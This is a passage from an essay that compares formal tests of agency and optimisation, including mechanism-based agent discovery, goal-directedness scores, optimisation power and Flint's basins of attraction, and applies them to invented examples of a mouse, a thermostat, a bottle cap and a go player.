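Two further experiments show which variable the mouse values and which one it controls. If the investigator makes the reward independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued position only as a means to the cheese. The reward has no downstream effects to cut off, so the mouse still responds to q under the same check, and the reward counts as something it values for its own sake.

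The investigator then disconnects the choice from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does. An agent's rule should stop responding to q as well, because no choice is better than any other. If the rule still responded, something other than the consequences would be causing the response.

An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. It runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, and the algorithm labels the first variable a utility and the second a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If the model has no terminal arrows, it contains no agent.

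The idea is somewhat persuasive because the rest of nature mostly doesn't behave this way. Scientists who work on causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For instance, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. A decision rule breaks that assumption because it depends on how other parts of the world work.

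Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, break ties in a fixed way, and be able to find out about the change. The proof also assumes that only decisions can have terminal arrows pointing at their mechanisms. This last assumption rules out false positives by definition, and a sceptic will ask whether it holds in borderline cases.

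Outside the proof, a failure to adapt is hard to interpret. A person who doesn't know about a change will carry on as before, just as a machine would. The investigator has to decide how long to wait and how much information to supply before concluding that a system cannot adapt. The investigator also has to decide what to count as the system. A program that has finished learning usually won't adjust when its actions start to have different effects, so Kenton and colleagues classify the trained program as a non-agent in general and the training process as an agent.

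The procedure can go wrong when there are several agents. If a person and a robot share the same utility, it merges them into one agent, even though they make their decisions separately and know different things. In another example, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's reward, while the second agent's choice affects the rewards of both. The first agent can get what it wants only by influencing how the second decides, and the procedure fails to identify the first as an agent. Kenton and colleagues present both cases as failures and leave fixing them to future work.

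MacDermott and colleagues object to the use of mechanism variables. Their original mouse, which sees the cheese and runs to it, has the same causal structure whether or not anyone draws p, q and the decision rule as separate variables, yet the procedure finds an agent only when they are drawn. They also object to giving a yes-or-no answer to what they regard as a matter of degree. The first objection seems to me too strong, since a diagram without mechanisms leaves out information that the test requires, but it does show that an investigator can't determine the test's result from an ordinary causal model.

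#### Two objections to judging by fit

Kenton and colleagues in turn have two objections to the agent-versus-device test. First, some policies are too small to compress. If a system makes a single two-way choice, its policy already has a very short description, and no goal could shorten it. Second, the test is based only on what a system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident, such as a rock that is the right size to block a pipe, may count as an agent.

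An invented clockwork mouse illustrates both. Put it on the ice in place of the real one, and let it turn right on every trial because its gears allow nothing else. A real mouse that has learned where the cheese usually is will also turn right every time, so the two leave identical records. With no inputs to react to and only two goals on the list, getting the cheese and avoiding it, the rules and the goals each give n right turns a probability of 1/(n + 1). P(agent) is therefore 50% for both mice after one trial and still 50% after a million. (The earlier mouse did better, at 85%, because it had two situations to respond to, so the objection about small policies bites hardest where a system has no inputs at all.)

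On MacDermott's score both mice get 0.69 nats, the maximum, because turning right is the best choice. If we then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and allow plenty of time for learning, the real mouse changes its policy and passes Kenton's test, while the clockwork mouse keeps turning right and fails. The clockwork mouse still gets 0.69 on MacDermott's score, even though turning right is now the worst choice, because consistent failure scores the same as consistent success.

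## Thermostats and other feedback controllers

A thermostat works by negative feedback: it responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the desired one in a way that closes the gap. A simple equation describes the room it controls:

dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + h·u

Here T is the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside. The first term is the heat lost through the walls, which grows with the difference between T and T_out. The second is the effect of the heater, which warms the room by h degrees an hour when on (u = 1) and does nothing when off (u = 0). The thermostat turns the heater on whenever T is below the set point and off otherwise.

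In an invented example, a room has a set point of 20 degrees, k is 0.1 per hour and h is 3 degrees an hour. When it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 20 loses 1.5 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains 1.5 with it on, so the thermostat holds the temperature by running the heater half the time. If an open window cools the room to 12 degrees and is then shut, the heater runs continuously and brings the room back to 20 in a little over four hours. In colder weather the heater runs for more of the day, and at −10 outside it never switches off. At −15 the room settles at 15 degrees even with the heater always on. The thermostat also can't hold the room at 20 on a day hotter than that, because it has no means of cooling.

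A room with a heater fixed at half power instead of a thermostat also settles at 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside, and it also recovers after someone opens a window. But if the outside temperature drops to freezing, the room cools to 15, whereas the thermostat keeps its room at 20 by running the heater two-thirds of the time.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that feedback of this kind is what makes behaviour purposeful. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and a desired one. The essay became central to cybernetics,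 a new field that studied control in machines and organisms together.

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. Feedback gave them a more exact test, because an observer can check whether the gap between the object's current state and the final condition controls what the object does next.

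They also separated a machine's purpose from its maker's purpose. People design clocks for a reason, but a clock's movement doesn't work towards a final condition. Someone can fire a gun for a definite purpose or at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different because pursuing a goal is part of how it operates.

The essay doesn't discuss thermostats, but its categories classify a thermostat alone differently from one combined with its boiler. The essay counts a soaring bird as passive because the energy the bird controls remains outside it. On a strict reading, a thermostat on a wall is also passive, since it only switches a boiler's energy on and off, and so it has no purpose, because only active behaviour can be purposeful. The thermostat, boiler and fuel together form an active system that uses negative feedback, so the combined system qualifies as purposeful.

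Feedback systems also differ in how far ahead they predict. An amoeba follows a source's current position, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Like the amoeba, an ordinary thermostat responds only to current conditions, so it can overshoot when the radiators stay hot after the boiler stops. In other machines, a late correction can be so large that the next one has to be larger still. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

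The definition has trouble with goals that don't exist. It requires all purposeful behaviour to involve signals from the goal at some point, but a person can spend an evening looking for a key that someone else has taken away. Similarly, when it is −15 degrees outside, the invented room never reaches 20, so no signal can come from a room at 20. The thermostat still keeps calling for heat, because it compares the temperature with an internal setting. The obvious repair is to require a comparison with an internal standard, but then an observer has to consider the object's internal organisation, which the 1943 method requires observers to ignore.

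The idea still has defenders, including Yin, who argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. On this view, a thermostat controls its sensor's reading, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two agree. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the reading stays high while the room goes cold. We would expect this if the thermostat's goal were to keep the sensor at 20, but not if its goal were to keep the room at 20, so anyone who tests the thermostat for a goal must first choose which goal to test for.

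### What the thermostat adds to the room

Suppose that without a thermostat the room would be equally likely to end the day in any of 32 one-degree bands. A thermostat that puts it in the best band has an optimisation power of log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If the owner insulates the walls so that only 8 bands are equally likely without the thermostat, the same thermostat producing the same temperature scores 3 bits. If the thermostat is instead compared with the half-power heater on a day when it is 5 degrees outside, it scores zero, because the room would have been at 20 degrees anyway.

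The score also depends on the length of the outcome. If the thermostat keeps the room in the right band for 24 hourly readings, and the default treats each reading as an independent draw from 32 bands, the day scores 120 bits. That default is unrealistic because real rooms change temperature slowly. If the default instead has the first reading determine all the others, the day scores 5 bits.

By Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization*, the invented room is an optimising system, because it returns to 20 degrees from any starting temperature as long as the outdoor temperature is between −10 and 20 degrees. But in steady weather the half-power room also returns to its target from any starting temperature, and a room with no heating returns to the outdoor temperature. An investigator who disturbs only the indoor temperature will therefore find a basin of attraction in all three rooms.

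Changing the weather distinguishes the two rooms if the investigator describes each by its indoor temperature alone. Over the same range of weather, the room with the thermostat ends up at 20 degrees, while the half-power room ends up anywhere from 5 to 35. If the description also includes the outdoor temperature, this difference disappears, because each room then tends towards about thirty combinations of indoor and outdoor temperature, counted in whole degrees. The thermostat room ends up at 20 in any weather, and the half-power room ends up 15 degrees warmer than outdoors. Flint's definition allows either description, although occupants care about the indoor temperature, which is the description that favours the thermostat.

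The thermostat does very well on retargetability. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 degrees gives the room a new target, and the thermostat holds it as robustly as before, now at outdoor temperatures from −8 to 22. The half-power heater can also be adjusted. Setting it to 60% brings the room to 23 degrees when it is 5 outside, but the room stays at 23 only while the outdoor temperature stays at 5. The thermostat's range of targets is narrow, however, since no dial setting makes it regulate humidity.

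A later measure of optimisation requires neither a ranking of outcomes nor a default distribution. The investigator warms the room slightly, waits, and measures how much of the extra warmth remains, then repeats the experiment with the heater locked to the schedule it would have followed without the disturbance. Dividing the first remainder by the second shows what the thermostat's response contributed, and the negative natural logarithm of this ratio is the score in nats.

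This is hard to calculate for an abrupt switch, so suppose the heater's power falls steadily from full at 19 degrees to zero at 21. Within that range, about 20% of the extra warmth remains after an hour if the thermostat can respond, and about 90% remains if the heater is locked, which gives a score of 1.5 nats. Below 19 degrees, the heater is at full power in both experiments, so the score is zero. After the window incident, the score therefore stays at zero for more than three and a half hours while the heater runs at full power.

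One way round this is to add up the effect over all starting temperatures. If a simplified room doesn't leak heat and the device can heat or cool it by at most p degrees an hour, the fraction of each small disturbance removed after t hours adds up to 2pt degrees, whatever the width of the zone of gradual response. With p = 1 and t = 10, the total is 20 degrees, which is the width of the range of starting temperatures that the device has time to bring to the set point. This total is a sensible measure of the whole system, but it doubles if the same thermostat is connected to equipment twice as powerful, so it is a poor measure of the thermostat itself.

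### Scoring the switch

Tests of behaviour distinguish the thermostat from the boiler. In the simplest model, the sensor reads either "cold" or "warm", each half the time, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off. If the target is the resulting room temperature and the goal is for it to be close to 20 degrees, a faultless thermostat scores 0.69 nats per decision on the measure designed by MacDermott and colleagues, the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese. A thermostat that makes the wrong choice one time in five scores 0.19, like the mouse with the same error rate. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats only warm rooms, also scores 0.69, like the mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

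A heater that is stuck on is right when the room is cold and wrong when it is warm. If cold and warm readings are equally common, and heating a warm room is as bad as failing to heat a cold one, the goal of 20 degrees predicts the heater's behavior no better than chance, so the heater scores zero. If the sensor reports "cold" 80% of the time, the heater is right 80% of the time and scores 0.19 nats for the same goal. In a winter with no warm readings, it scores 0.69 nats, the same as a working thermostat.

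If the investigator leaves the goal open, the stuck heater scores 0.69 in any weather, because a system whose goal was to make the room as hot as possible would also leave the heater on. MacDermott and colleagues' advice to choose a target outside the system doesn't help, since room temperature is already outside it. The investigator needs a reason to exclude "as hot as possible" from the list of goals, and the behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

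Real thermostats create the opposite problem. To avoid constant switching, many turn the heat off only when the room is a degree too warm and on only when it is a degree too cold. In the invented room at 5 degrees outside, the temperature then rises from 19 to 21 in about 80 minutes and takes another 80 to fall back. The thermostat therefore spends as much time moving the room away from 20 as towards it. If the goal is to keep the room as close as possible to 20 at every moment, this good thermostat scores roughly zero. It scores well only if the goal also includes reducing wear on the boiler.

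### Rules and goals of equal length

Orseau and colleagues relay Dennett's view that the thermostat is on a "knife edge". An observer can describe it by a rule, which is to start heating if the temperature is below the setting, or by a goal, which is to keep the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple. With two readings and two actions there are only four fixed rules, and it is easy to find four goals that lead to the same behaviour:

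| Goal for the room | Rule that produces the same behaviour |
|---|---|
| As close to 20 degrees as possible | Heat when cold |
| As far from 20 degrees as possible | Heat when warm |
| As hot as possible | Always heat |
| As cold as possible | Never heat |

Suppose the observer weights the four rules equally, weights the goals equally, and gives each rule and goal a single error rate for both readings. Any record then has the same probability under each goal as under the matching rule. P(agent) therefore starts at 50% and stays there, whatever the system does.

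In the grid world and the example of the mouse that ran to the cheese twenty times, each goal had a single error rate, while under the rules each response had to be learned separately. On the same assumption, if the thermostat responds correctly to ten cold readings and ten warm ones, the rules give that record a probability of 1/121, the same as for the mouse. The goal "close to 20" gives it 1/21. So does "far from 20", because averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1 includes a system that always acts against its goal. The other two goals contribute almost nothing, so the average over the four goals is about 1/42. P(agent) is therefore 121/163, or about 74%.

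P(agent) is 50% after one reading of each kind and about 96% after a hundred of each. The evidence for agency grows without limit, but it comes entirely from the assumption about errors. If the observer instead assumes that goals have a separate error rate for each reading and rules have a single one, P(agent) after the same twenty correct responses is about 26%.

There are reasons to prefer the first assumption. A mechanical fault often affects one response and not another, as when a sensor sticks in cold weather, and someone who pursues a goal carelessly is likely to be careless throughout. But this is a prior belief about how devices and agents usually fail, and observing a thermostat that never fails provides no evidence for it.

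The stuck heater gets the same results as the working thermostat. Its twenty "on" responses have a probability of 1/121 under the rules and about 1/42 under the goals, this time because of the goals "as hot as possible" and "as cold as possible". An observer who accepts the 74% figure for the thermostat has to accept it for the broken heater too.

Weighting descriptions by their length doesn't remove the difficulty. If a rule and a goal make identical predictions and the rule is 3 bits shorter, it starts with eight times the weight and P(agent) stays at 1/9. If the goal is 3 bits shorter, P(agent) stays at 8/9. The choice of programming language can easily produce a 3-bit difference, and for a system this small no amount of observation will overcome it. Dennett's knife edge therefore accurately describes the calculation, at least when rules and goals have the same pattern of errors.

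### Three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, the weather, or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs.

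McCarthy concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he insists on them partly as a provocation. He sees a modest benefit for thermostats as a class, because they measure and represent temperature in many ways but the same three beliefs fit them all. He prefers the most economical set of beliefs that accounts for a machine's behaviour, so he ascribes none to stones, which do nothing. Complexity isn't his criterion, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but harder to ascribe beliefs or goals to.

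The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a book passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the three beliefs in reply. He admired McCarthy's courage. Futility Closet presents Searle's response as the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for handling Chinese symbols and produces convincing answers without understanding them.

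The argument is about understanding, and McCarthy doesn't claim that the thermostat understands. He writes that we need not suppose it understands the concept of "too cold", since the structure of the sentence we use to state its belief belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. The remaining dispute is whether something can have a belief without understanding it. McCarthy's criteria for belief allow this, and an argument that understanding requires more than behaviour doesn't show that belief does too.

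#### Controllers as models of the world

Control theorists have a different reason for attributing something like beliefs to controllers. According to a slogan from cybernetics, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The internal model principle, a family of results in control theory, makes this more exact. Under certain assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out those assumptions and ask whether such a model amounts to a set of beliefs.

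They divide the world into an environment that produces disturbances, a plant (here, the room) and a controller. They assume first that, wherever the whole system starts, the environment and the plant eventually reach the target states and stay there. They also assume that once this has happened the controller runs by itself, without reacting to the plant. If both assumptions hold, there is a map μ from states of the whole system to states of the controller for which

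μ(next state of the whole system) = next controller state after μ(present state)

In other words, an observer can let the world move on one step and then look up the controller's state, or look up the controller's state first and then let that move on one step. Both give the same answer. Baltieri and colleagues call the controller a model in this sense. An older version of the principle concludes that the controller models the environment alone. That conclusion also assumes that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice.

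An invented heater with a clock shows how this leads to beliefs. The weather goes through a fixed cycle of dry day, dry night, wet day and wet night, and the room needs heat only at night. The clock has two positions, day and night. It corrects itself if the room ever leaves the target range, but otherwise it keeps running. When the clock is in the night position, the night outside may be dry or wet, so Baltieri and colleagues would interpret that position as the belief "dry night or wet night". At the next step the clock moves to day, and the belief changes to "dry day or wet day", as it should.

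They prove that every model of this kind has such an interpretation, in which the controller updates its beliefs consistently with a version of Bayes' rule that uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. The reasoning is rudimentary, since observations make no difference to the beliefs and no two beliefs overlap. The map μ also exists only in a theorist's description of the two systems, so the theorem doesn't identify a part of the controller that stores the model.

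An ordinary thermostat probably falls outside the theorem. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller violates the second assumption if it works by error feedback in the presence of noise and its target includes some margin for error. Such a controller has to keep reacting to stay within the margin, as a thermostat does in a draughty room. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the thermostat has beliefs, but it doesn't rule them out either, since a controller can have a Bayesian interpretation without being a model in this narrow sense.

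This is almost the reverse of McCarthy's position. He attributes beliefs to a thermostat because its state follows what its sensor detects, while the clock-driven heater counts as having beliefs under a theorem that applies only when the controller can do without a sensor. "Belief" means something different in each account, and neither shows that a controller would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

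### When the heater becomes a cooler

When the upstairs of his house was too hot, McCarthy wondered whether one of the thermostats "mistakenly believed" that something was too cold. None did; a valve had stuck when a controller tried to turn off the hot water. He imagined a better system that, unlike an ordinary thermostat, would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they failed. His family did the adapting for the existing system, by shutting everything down and letting both floors warm up together.

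This is the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for when they replace the heater with a cooler. Suppose the cooler in the invented room lowers the temperature by 3 degrees an hour and it is 30 degrees outside. A suitable controller could keep the room at 20 by running the cooler a third of the time. The old thermostat still follows its original rule, so it switches the cooler on below 20 and off above 20. A room that starts at 21 warms up to 30 with the cooler idle, and one that starts at 19 cools towards zero with the cooler running. The feedback is now positive, so every error grows, but the thermostat does not change its rule.

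A thermostat's failure to change its rule is evidence against agency only where a different rule would do better, and few other changes would make a different rule better. If somebody knocks a hole in the wall or installs a heater with twice the power, the thermostat keeps its rule, but so would a person operating the switch, because "heat when cold" is still the best rule.

A thermostat would need only a small modification to pass the test for this one change. Suppose an engineer adds a relay that swaps "on" and "off" whenever the room has been moving away from the set point for an hour. On the hot day, the room starts at 21 and warms for an hour, the relay switches over, and the cooler brings the room back to 20. The modified thermostat has apparently changed its policy because its actions had different effects.

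Whether the improved thermostat's policy has changed depends on what we count as the policy. If the policy is the response to the present temperature, it has changed from "on when cold" to "on when warm". If it is the response to the whole history of temperatures, including the past hour, the relay was part of it from the beginning and the policy has not changed. The mouse on the ice avoids this ambiguity because it learns between trials and its policy covers only a single trial. A room has no natural trials, so an investigator has to decide how long one lasts, and that decision can determine whether the improved thermostat passes.

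#### Crediting the designers

An ordinary thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with its designers, who would probably have built it differently if it were meant to control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight rather than a problem, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Unlike the other tests, the argument explains why so many living rooms have a switch with the rule "heat when cold". That would be an unlikely accident, and it happened because people knew what heaters do. The argument also helps with prediction. If manufacturers started selling coolers instead of heaters, next year's thermostats would have the opposite rule, which someone who looked only at this year's thermostats would not predict.

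But the thermostat itself contributes nothing to this adaptation. The clock and the gun, which Rosenblueth and colleagues chose as machines without purposes of their own, pass the test in the same way. Clockmakers would have used different gears if days had 30 hours, and gunsmiths would have changed the sights if bullets curved to the left. The heater fixed at half power would also pass, because its maker would have chosen another setting for another climate. Once the designers are part of the system, a device can pass without feedback, and the test cannot separate a thermostat from any other useful product.

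The procedure may even find the wrong goal when it checks what the combined system values for its own sake. Suppose a company designs thermostats because warm customers buy more of them. If its sales no longer depended on room temperature, perhaps because a government had agreed to buy the entire output whatever its quality, the company would have no reason to adapt the thermostat to a new kind of heater. By that check, the combined system's goal is sales, and warm rooms are only a means to them. The check would give a different result for a person who built an identical thermostat for her own bedroom.

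It is more accurate to divide the credit between the thermostat and its designers. Once installed, the thermostat and its heater can return the room to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window, without the designers. But choosing a new rule when a cooler replaces the heater takes the designers, and if they have died or moved on to other work, nothing left in the house can do it.

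## Bottle caps and other objects that only constrain

A thermostat responds to the temperature. Many objects influence what happens without responding to anything, by ruling out some outcomes. A fence does this, as does a market rule that forbids certain trades. In his 2018 post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to argue against a family of definitions of an optimiser. He credits the example to Abram Demski, who came up with it in conversation.

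Filan argues against the idea that a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. Optimisation power is one version of this idea. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. The cap keeps it inside, so the definition implies that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks it plainly isn't, because the cap is just a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimising.

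Suppose a bottle holds 100 molecules, and each is equally likely by default to end up inside or outside, independently of the rest. All 100 would stay inside by chance with probability 1 in 2^100, so the cap scores 100 bits. A cap that loses ten molecules still scores about 56. A real half-litre bottle holds about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so with the same default its cap would score about that many bits, while a person who sorts a pack of cards scores 226.

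A different default lowers the score. If the only danger is a 50% chance that someone knocks the bottle over and empties it, the molecules all stay or all leave together, so the cap scores 1 bit. But the score reaches zero only if the water would certainly have stayed in without the cap. The formula also counts the same water twice. If we remove the bottle and keep the cap, the water escapes just as surely, so the bottle also scores 100 bits.

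### A simpler description

Filan himself replies that Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation, and that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a better description of a cap.

*Measuring Optimization Power* also says that a description in terms of optimisation is likely to be the best one when we can disturb a system and fail to predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A capped bottle comes surprisingly close to meeting this condition, because we can't follow the molecules as they collide but can predict that they will still be in the bottle in an hour. It falls short only because the cap's shape predicts that outcome just as well. The shape also lets us predict correctly where assuming a desire to keep the water in would mislead us, such as whether the cap will resist when someone unscrews it.

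Filan is uneasy about this reply because some optimisers make complicated mistakes that anyone with their source code could easily predict. For example, someone who has read the code of a chess program with several known bugs can predict every blunder, which they couldn't do by assuming only that the program wants to win. Yet the program is still searching for winning moves. This matters to Filan because he would like people to be able to tell from a program's code whether it optimises, before they run it.

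Filan offers a second case, his own liver. It is a complicated organ with no short mechanical description, so the reply about rigid objects doesn't apply. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. Under the definition he is criticising, the liver is therefore optimising his bank balance. He thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, although he concedes that this describes its behaviour less precisely.

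One could answer that "keeps the body healthy" predicts the liver's behaviour as well as "maximises the bank balance" does, and that the two goals make different predictions when health and money conflict. Suppose a drug company pays volunteers a bonus if their bodies clear a drug slowly. A liver that optimised for money would slow down, whereas a real one would clear the drug at its usual rate. This rules out the bank balance as the liver's goal, but the liver still counts as an optimiser of health. The definition also gives no reason to run the experiment, since it depends only on how much worse things would be without a liver.

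### Water that does not come back

Flint's definition gives a different result for the cap. *The ground of optimization* treats the bottle, cap and water as one system, whose target set is the arrangements with all the water inside. The system reaches that set only if it starts there, so its basin of attraction is the same set. An optimising system needs a basin larger than its target, so this one isn't an optimising system. If someone moves a molecule outside, it has no tendency to return. Flint compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together but don't gather from elsewhere to form a rock.

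In the example with 100 molecules, Yudkowsky's formula compares the one arrangement with every molecule inside the bottle to all 2^100 arrangements. Flint compares that arrangement to the arrangements that lead to it, of which there is only one.

A commenter under the essay objected that water in a bottle cap evaporates, so from many starting states it tends towards a state with no water in the cap. The commenter added that one can't dismiss this as a drift towards disorder, because people and robots also make their surroundings more disordered as they work. Flint replied that the commenter had misread the example, which concerns a cap on a bottle, not water in a cap. But he accepted that a container built to evaporate water poured anywhere into it and condense it in the middle would be an optimising system. He compared it to a ball rolling down a hill, which also has nothing resembling agency.

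This concession also affects the bottle. If we shake a capped bottle that is half full, the water splashes over the walls and then settles into a still pool. If the target is a still pool rather than water anywhere inside the bottle, the target set is much smaller than the basin, and the capped bottle is an optimising system. The cap makes the system more robust, since without it a hard shake would throw some of the water out for good. Flint's verdict is right for the target he considered, but not for every target an investigator might choose. The bottle still scores badly on retargetability, because no tiny change to the cap would make the water settle somewhere else.

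#### Which part of a person makes money

For the liver, Flint again considers a whole system, this time made up of a person trying to make money and the rest of the economy. Its basin contains the states in which the person is healthy and has that goal, and its target is a high bank balance. There is no highest balance, so the target is a direction more than a fixed set. People can overcome many obstacles to making money, so the whole qualifies as an optimising system. As with the planet and its star, Flint refuses to say whether the liver is the part doing the optimising. He thinks that question is as misguided as asking whether a car's fuel pump is the true engine of its motion because the car won't move without it.

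Flint is right that a part can be necessary without controlling the goal, but he gives up too early on telling the two kinds of part apart. His own idea of retargetability helps distinguish them. A small change in the brain might lead a person who pursues money to pursue fame with equal persistence. Damage to the liver would only make the person worse at making money, and after a transplant of a healthy liver, the person would go on pursuing money as before.

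### How many things a cap can do

The tests of behaviour need a list of outputs, and a cap doesn't obviously have one. If its only possible output is "sealed", the most that MacDermott and colleagues' score can reach is ln 1, or 0. The agent-versus-device test is equally uninformative. Every rule and every goal predicts the only possible output with certainty, so M_d and M_g are both 1 and P(agent) stays at 50%. (The formula that Orseau and colleagues print for goals would give 1 in 12 after ten observations, because it sets aside some probability for mistakes even when no mistake is possible.)

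An investigator might instead describe the cap as "choosing" between sealed and open, with the water as its target. Sealed is the better choice for keeping the water in, and the cap is always sealed, so it scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. A third investigator might list eight positions, from fully tight to fully loose, where only the tightest keeps the water in. The results below are for the same motionless cap, and P(agent) is calculated after ten observations with two candidate goals, keeping the water in and letting it out.

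| Outputs on the list | Goal-directedness score per decision (nats) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0 | 50% |
| Sealed or open | 0.69 | 50% |
| Eight positions | 2.08 | 99.9% |

The last figure arises because the rules learn the frequency of each position separately, as they did in the grid world. They assign ten tight readings in a row a probability of 1 in 19,448, while each of the two goals assigns them 1 in 11. The length of the record also matters. If the model gives the cap one sealed-or-open decision per second, an hour on a shelf adds up to about 2,495 nats.

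MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can depend on how finely the investigator describes the decision. They also read the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so they could say that a bad choice of variables produced the cap's high score, but the formula doesn't rule out that choice. Requiring that the system could have decided differently would exclude the cap, but it would also exclude a clockwork mouse, which can't turn left any more than a cap can unscrew itself. A person can turn the cap to any of the eight positions, but then the person makes the choice.

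The simplicity reply can break the 50% tie if the observer weights descriptions by length, because "stays where it is" is presumably shorter than "acts so as to keep the water in". *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) doubts that there is a fact for such a test to find. It treats goal-based descriptions as optional, says that a system generally has many of them, and questions whether anyone can use them to separate agents from non-agents, even in principle. It also objects that Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start. On this view, the three rows of the table are three ways of describing a cap, which would explain why the numbers vary so much but would make it hard to say what is wrong with the third row.

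#### A rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues do think something is wrong with it. In their example, a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If someone replaced the pipe with a wider one, the rock would stay the same size and the water would flow past.

We can run the same experiment on a bottle cap. Suppose we fill the bottle with fermenting ginger beer, which gives off enough gas to eventually burst the glass if the cap stays tight. A person who wanted to keep the drink would loosen the cap a little. The cap doesn't loosen itself, so it fails the adaptation test no matter how many positions the investigator has listed for it.

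The rock and the cap differ in where they came from. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so the cap, like a thermostat, passes the test when we include the process that created it. Nothing would have made the rock larger to fit a larger pipe.

### A master behind the player

The cap makes a great difference to the water without optimising. Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite case, in which something optimises without making a difference to the outcome. The title refers to a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Filan's version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She couldn't have avoided shooting him, but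 she still seems responsible because the chip was never activated.

Filan's counterpart example is a fairly good go player who thinks through possible moves and picks those that make winning more likely. The go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind the player and will take over if the player starts to blunder, dies or vanishes. Removing the player would make a win more likely, but it would be absurd to conclude that the player is trying to lose.

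Suppose the player wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%. The default probability of a win is then 99%, so a win by the player counts as about 0.015 bits of optimisation power. If nobody stood behind the player and random moves won one game in a million, the same win with the same moves would count as 20 bits.

The goal-directedness score also goes wrong, in a stranger way. Suppose the game comes down to one choice between a good move, after which the player wins 60% of the time, and a bad move, after which Shin takes over and wins 99% of the time. A player who always makes the good move scores 0.69 nats for the goal of winning, which is the maximum, even though the good move makes winning less likely in this model. The mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score for the same reason. If Shin were no better than the player, both moves would lead to a win 60%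 of the time and the score would be zero.

Filan says that Flint's definition handles the case well, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than the player. The player, the board and Shin together tend towards a win, but they would do so even if the player were a beginner who placed stones at random, because Shin would step in. Flint's definition therefore classifies the whole group correctly but doesn't settle whether the player is trying to win.

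#### Mistaken players

A commenter under Filan's second post isn't convinced by the example. If the player cares only that their side wins, then failing to hand over to Shin is a shortcoming, though the player may still be good at something else, such as winning unaided or having fun. Anyone who argues this way has to limit which goals are allowed, because otherwise everyone would count as excellent at the goal of doing exactly what they do. The commenter favours allowing only simple goals.

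The commenter also notes that this doesn't deal with false beliefs. For example, a woman might have spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. Judged by results, her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to consider what the button does in most of the worlds she might be in, given her evidence. That requires a prior over worlds. If we use the same prior for everyone, people who started from a different one will look foolish. If we use her own, we first have to find out what it is.

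The agent-versus-device test can account for this, because Orseau and colleagues allow a goal-pursuing policy to plan with an uncertain model of its environment and to revise that model with experience. If the observer assumes that the go player wants to win and plans for a game without Shin, the observer can predict the moves well. But then the observer has to supply the player's beliefs as well as the goal, as Dennett's predictor does.

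The adaptation test can also give the right verdict if the player has a chance to find out about Shin. A player who cared only about the result, and who learned over many games that blunders bring in Shin, would start to blunder on purpose.

### Attempts to repair the definition

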